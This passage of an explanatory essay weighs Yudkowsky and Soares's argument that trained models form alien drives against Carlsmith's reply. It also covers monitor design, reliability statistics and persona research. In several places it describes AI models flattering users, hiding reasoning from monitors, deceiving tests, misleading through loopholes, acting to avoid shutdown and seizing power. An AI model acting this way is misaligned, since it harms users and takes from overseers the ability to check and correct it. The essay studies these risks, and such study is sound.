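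He does not think the problems with written reasoning are necessarily insurmountable. OpenAI is trying to combine written reasoning with monitors that have direct access to a network's internal activity, and Lindsey's team is also working on such monitors. They could detect thinking that a model never writes down. But training the model to satisfy the monitors would reward it for internal activity that looks harmless, and the problem in the table could return inside the network.

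## Whether a model that works differently can be relied on

Aspirin worked for decades before anyone understood how, but around 1980 researchers linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal illness in children recovering from flu or chickenpox. So people can often rely on something they don't understand, but it may still fail in cases nobody thought to check.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect trained models to fail like this, with far worse results. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online supplement, they argue that a model's good behaviour will not last once it gains power or meets situations unlike its training, because its mechanisms differ from a person's. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has written a long reply.

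### From unfamiliar mechanisms to unwanted goals

The argument is about a model's *drives*, its lasting tendencies to bring about some outcomes rather than others. It has four steps:

1. Training strengthens whatever mechanisms produce good scores, whether or not engineers would have chosen them.
2. These mechanisms differ from the ones evolution gave people, including those behind kindness and honesty.
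3. The resulting drives produce good behaviour in training but diverge from human drives when circumstances change.
4. A system far more capable than people could remake the world to suit its drives, and people would find almost nothing of value in the result.

Beavers show how selection by results can go wrong. They plug holes when they hear running water, but *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the supplement, cites studies in which they ignored visible leaks that people had silenced. In the wild, the sound and the leak occur together, so a drive to stop the sound was good enough. Yudkowsky and Soares think chatbots picked up a habit of flattery in a similar way. Training often rewarded answers that users liked, and such data fits the goal "get the user's approval" as well as it fits "help the user". This is a case of underspecification. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to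 GPT-4o because it flattered people too much.

*Human Values Are Contingent* traces kindness to a shortcut. Early humans needed to predict one another, and each could use their own brain as a rough model of someone else's. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that this is why people wince when they see a rock land on another person's toe. A network starts training without a human-like brain, so it has to learn about people as something unlike itself. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* explains honesty similarly. Our ancestors had to seem honest before they were clever enough to work out when lying was safe. A small genome could not hold a complete guide to lying, so it was simpler for evolution to produce people who really cared about honesty, at least some of the time. A network trained by gradient descent can store a huge number of conversational patterns, so it has less need for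 that shortcut.

These stories about prehistory are partly guesswork, but the argument needs only the weaker claim that kindness depended on a particular history. Lions often kill other lions' cubs, so evolution does not always produce kindness. The harder problem for Yudkowsky and Soares is that a model might become dependably honest by some other route. They write that where the challenges for AI and people overlap, "there are many other ways to perform the work", which could also be true of honesty. They reply that people would not be satisfied with just any substitute for honesty or friendship, since many substitutes would produce the same behavior only while it was advantageous.

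Most of what a language model first learns comes from human writing, but this doesn't necessarily give it human drives. It can learn to predict kind people without becoming kind. *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?* compares this to an actress who learns to predict every drunk in a bar, which she does better when she is sober.

The third step depends on how many options a system has. *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?* argues that a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person, would constantly face extreme cases because it could do so many new things. It quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns that a system whose objective leaves something out will often push that thing to an extreme. Suppose a program manages five hectares of wheat and five of woodland, and its score counts only the wheat. With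 the same flawed score, a program that can convert only one hectare of woodland to wheat would leave four, while one that can convert all five would leave none.

### Carlsmith's reply

Human text matters more in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay Carlsmith (2025) wrote shortly before joining Anthropic. A language model learns from human text what "honest" and "helpful" mean before engineers start training it to be an assistant. Early humans had no concept of genes, so natural selection could not have given them the goal of spreading their genes. Carlsmith grants that a model can understand honesty without caring about it, but he thinks the concept is more likely to shape the model's motives if the model learns it early.

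He adds that fairly simple training has produced assistants that usually behave well, even in situations somewhat unlike their training. Pessimists, he says, treat each strange episode as evidence that AI is hard to make safe but overlook the many ordinary conversations that suggest it is easier. One reader of the essay objected that a system that cared only about its reward would also behave well while people could control it. This is a fair objection to inferring motives from good behaviour, but it is less persuasive as an account of everything models do, since current models also misbehave. Carlsmith finds that they mostly do so for reasons people recognise, such as finishing a task or avoiding shutdown.

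But his argument doesn't depend on models having human-like motives, and he thinks it quite plausible that a full understanding of current models would reveal very strange ones. His main objection is that Yudkowsky and Soares move too quickly from "this model will do something odd on some inputs" to "this model will do something catastrophic on the inputs that matter". For example, faint changes to an image can trick a classifier into calling a cat a dog, but the same classifier may still label new photographs of cats well enough to be useful.

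Carlsmith applies this to honesty. He imagines two models, one with the human concept of honesty and one with a slightly different concept, which he calls "schmonesty". The two concepts agree on every case in training but differ on some others. The second model is harder to predict, but it will tell a dangerous lie only if the concepts differ in a case where lying is dangerous. People's concepts of honesty also differ. Two colleagues may disagree about whether it is dishonest to leave a customer's false belief uncorrected, and both may still be trusted with the till.

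How closely the concepts have to match depends on what the model does with them. If a powerful system tried to create the best possible future, a small mistake about what is good could ruin the result, as it did with the woodland. Carlsmith doesn't want anyone to build such a system yet. He wants models that follow instructions and reject certain actions, such as resisting shutdown, whatever those actions might achieve. Such a model uses its concept of honesty to rule out dishonest options, rather than to search for the most honest act imaginable. Ruling out options takes a less exact concept, just as recognising a cat takes a less exact concept than drawing the most cat-like picture possible.

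Carlsmith also questions whether a model that wants power would try to seize it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that at least one of a model's many drives will be impossible to satisfy, so the model will always have some reason to want more resources. Carlsmith replies that other motives, or the risk of failing, could outweigh that reason unless the model could take over with almost no risk or sacrifice. This reply works best for systems of middling ability, whose options people can still restrict, and he is mainly concerned with those systems.

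### When ordinary reliability is too low

A photo app that mislabels one picture in a thousand is good enough for most people. A much lower failure rate could be unacceptable if a single failure were catastrophic. Suppose a model fails in one out of every million situations where it could do irreversible harm. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one in a million such situations is

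$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 63\%.$$

Copies of one model do not fail independently, because they have the same weights. Carlsmith hopes that if a few copies misbehaved on unusual inputs, people could use the others to deal with the problem. That could work if only those few met the unusual inputs, but not if something new, such as a change in technology, affected all the copies at once.

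The comparison with image classifiers also leaves out deliberate search. Classifiers do much worse on images designed to fool them, as the experiment with controversial images showed, but most photographs aren't designed that way. A model that works towards a goal searches for ways to reach it. If it must make money without lying, it may find a plan that misleads people without stating anything false. Carlsmith considers such loopholes one of the two biggest problems for his approach (the other is deciding how much weight a model should give its rules). He points out that even a model with a perfectly human concept of honesty could find them. A concept unlike ours would make the loopholes harder to predict.

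Unlike an image classifier, a model that understood the purpose of a test might do well on it to mislead its makers about what it will do later. Good results would then be weak evidence of how it behaves outside the test. Carlsmith is very worried about such deception and treats it as a separate problem that developers have to solve before they can trust their evidence about new situations.

If a model is not deceptive, whether it can be relied on depends largely on how new the dangerous situations are to it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a system to keep moving far from its training as it becomes more intelligent. Carlsmith thinks developers could increase a model's abilities while it has no opportunity to do serious harm, then test it thoroughly at that level before giving it more freedom. If companies were patient enough to do this, dangerous situations would differ less from what the model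 had been tested on, but some difference would remain because a harmless test can only imitate a real opportunity to cause a disaster.

Carlsmith accepts that AI that might destroy the world has to meet "radically higher" standards than an image classifier. He says relying on strange drives in systems smarter than people is extremely dangerous, and he wants early AI systems to help find an alternative. His reply therefore answers the claim that unfamiliar drives make disaster nearly certain well, but it doesn't show that the risk is low.

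### Whether outcome training wears away human concepts

Carlsmith's point about human text would be weaker if later training replaced what the model learned from that text. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that a language model first learns to simulate many characters, real and fictional, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. As evidence, they mention that assistants often express frustration with difficult tasks, although nobody explicitly trained them to.

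*The Persona Selection Model* also compares the model to an actor, but it predicts behaviour from the character being played, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares worry about the actor playing it. It is hard to tell from ordinary conversations who is right. If the character controls what the model does, people can use their knowledge of human characters to predict what it will do in new situations. If the model has other drives, it might drop the role when playing it stopped earning a reward.

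Marks and colleagues leave open whether models will keep behaving like characters as companies use more *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for its results. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) offers some evidence that this training can weaken what a model learned earlier. Its researchers took models that had learned compassion for animals and trained them further to be helpful. Both reinforcement learning and training on sample answers reduced the compassion, but reinforcement learning did so with fewer examples. The reward came from models of human preferences that did not account for animal welfare.

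The experiment concerns one value, compassion, which the reward ignored, and how much of it survived depended on the subject of the later training. Honesty might last better if the reward depended on it. The compassion may also have been suppressed rather than destroyed, so the right prompt or further training might bring it back. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) proposes introducing the desired character from the start of training on text, in the expectation that values learned early will last longer.

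### Mechanism, goals and predictability

The dispute confuses three questions: whether a model's mechanism is like a person's, whether its goals are, and whether people can predict what it will do in new situations. A burglar and the police officer chasing him have the same kind of brain but want different things. Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, writes in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that even such a system would need good social motives, and that nobody yet knows what code would produce them. In an interview with Shapira, *AI Genius Returns To Warn Of "Ruthless Sociopathic AI"*, he says he expects the next generation of AI to be less friendly than today's Claude seems to be.

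Human concepts do not guarantee good goals either. Carlsmith notes that a machine devoted to making as many paperclips as possible would have a "human-like" motive in his sense if it meant by "paperclip" what people mean. And someone with the right goal can still fail, as one of these cases shows:

| | Reliable | Unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| **Human mechanism** | In January 2009 birds disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549. The pilots landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. | In June 2009 Air France Flight 447 lost its airspeed readings. A pilot kept raising the nose, the plane stalled, and all 228 people on board died. |
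| **Different mechanism** | In the late 1990s a system built around neural networks read several million bank cheques a day. | In 2025 an updated GPT-4o flattered users so much that OpenAI withdrew the update. |

The pilots of the two planes had the same kind of brain and the same goal, to keep everyone on board alive. Having similar brains did help afterwards, because people could understand how a startled pilot might misread the situation, and airlines could train other pilots to respond better. People cannot assume, as Pachocki warns, that a trained model will apply what it learned to new situations as a person would, so they need other evidence.

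Tests on large numbers of real cheques gave evidence that the cheque reader described by Yann LeCun and colleagues in 1998 could be relied on. The system left cheques it could not read with enough confidence for people to handle, so it didn't have to get every strange case right. Banks could correct a misread amount, and OpenAI could withdraw its update within days. An unfamiliar mechanism is much easier to rely on when people can test it on cases like those it will handle, take over the doubtful ones and undo its mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about systems for which none of this would be possible.
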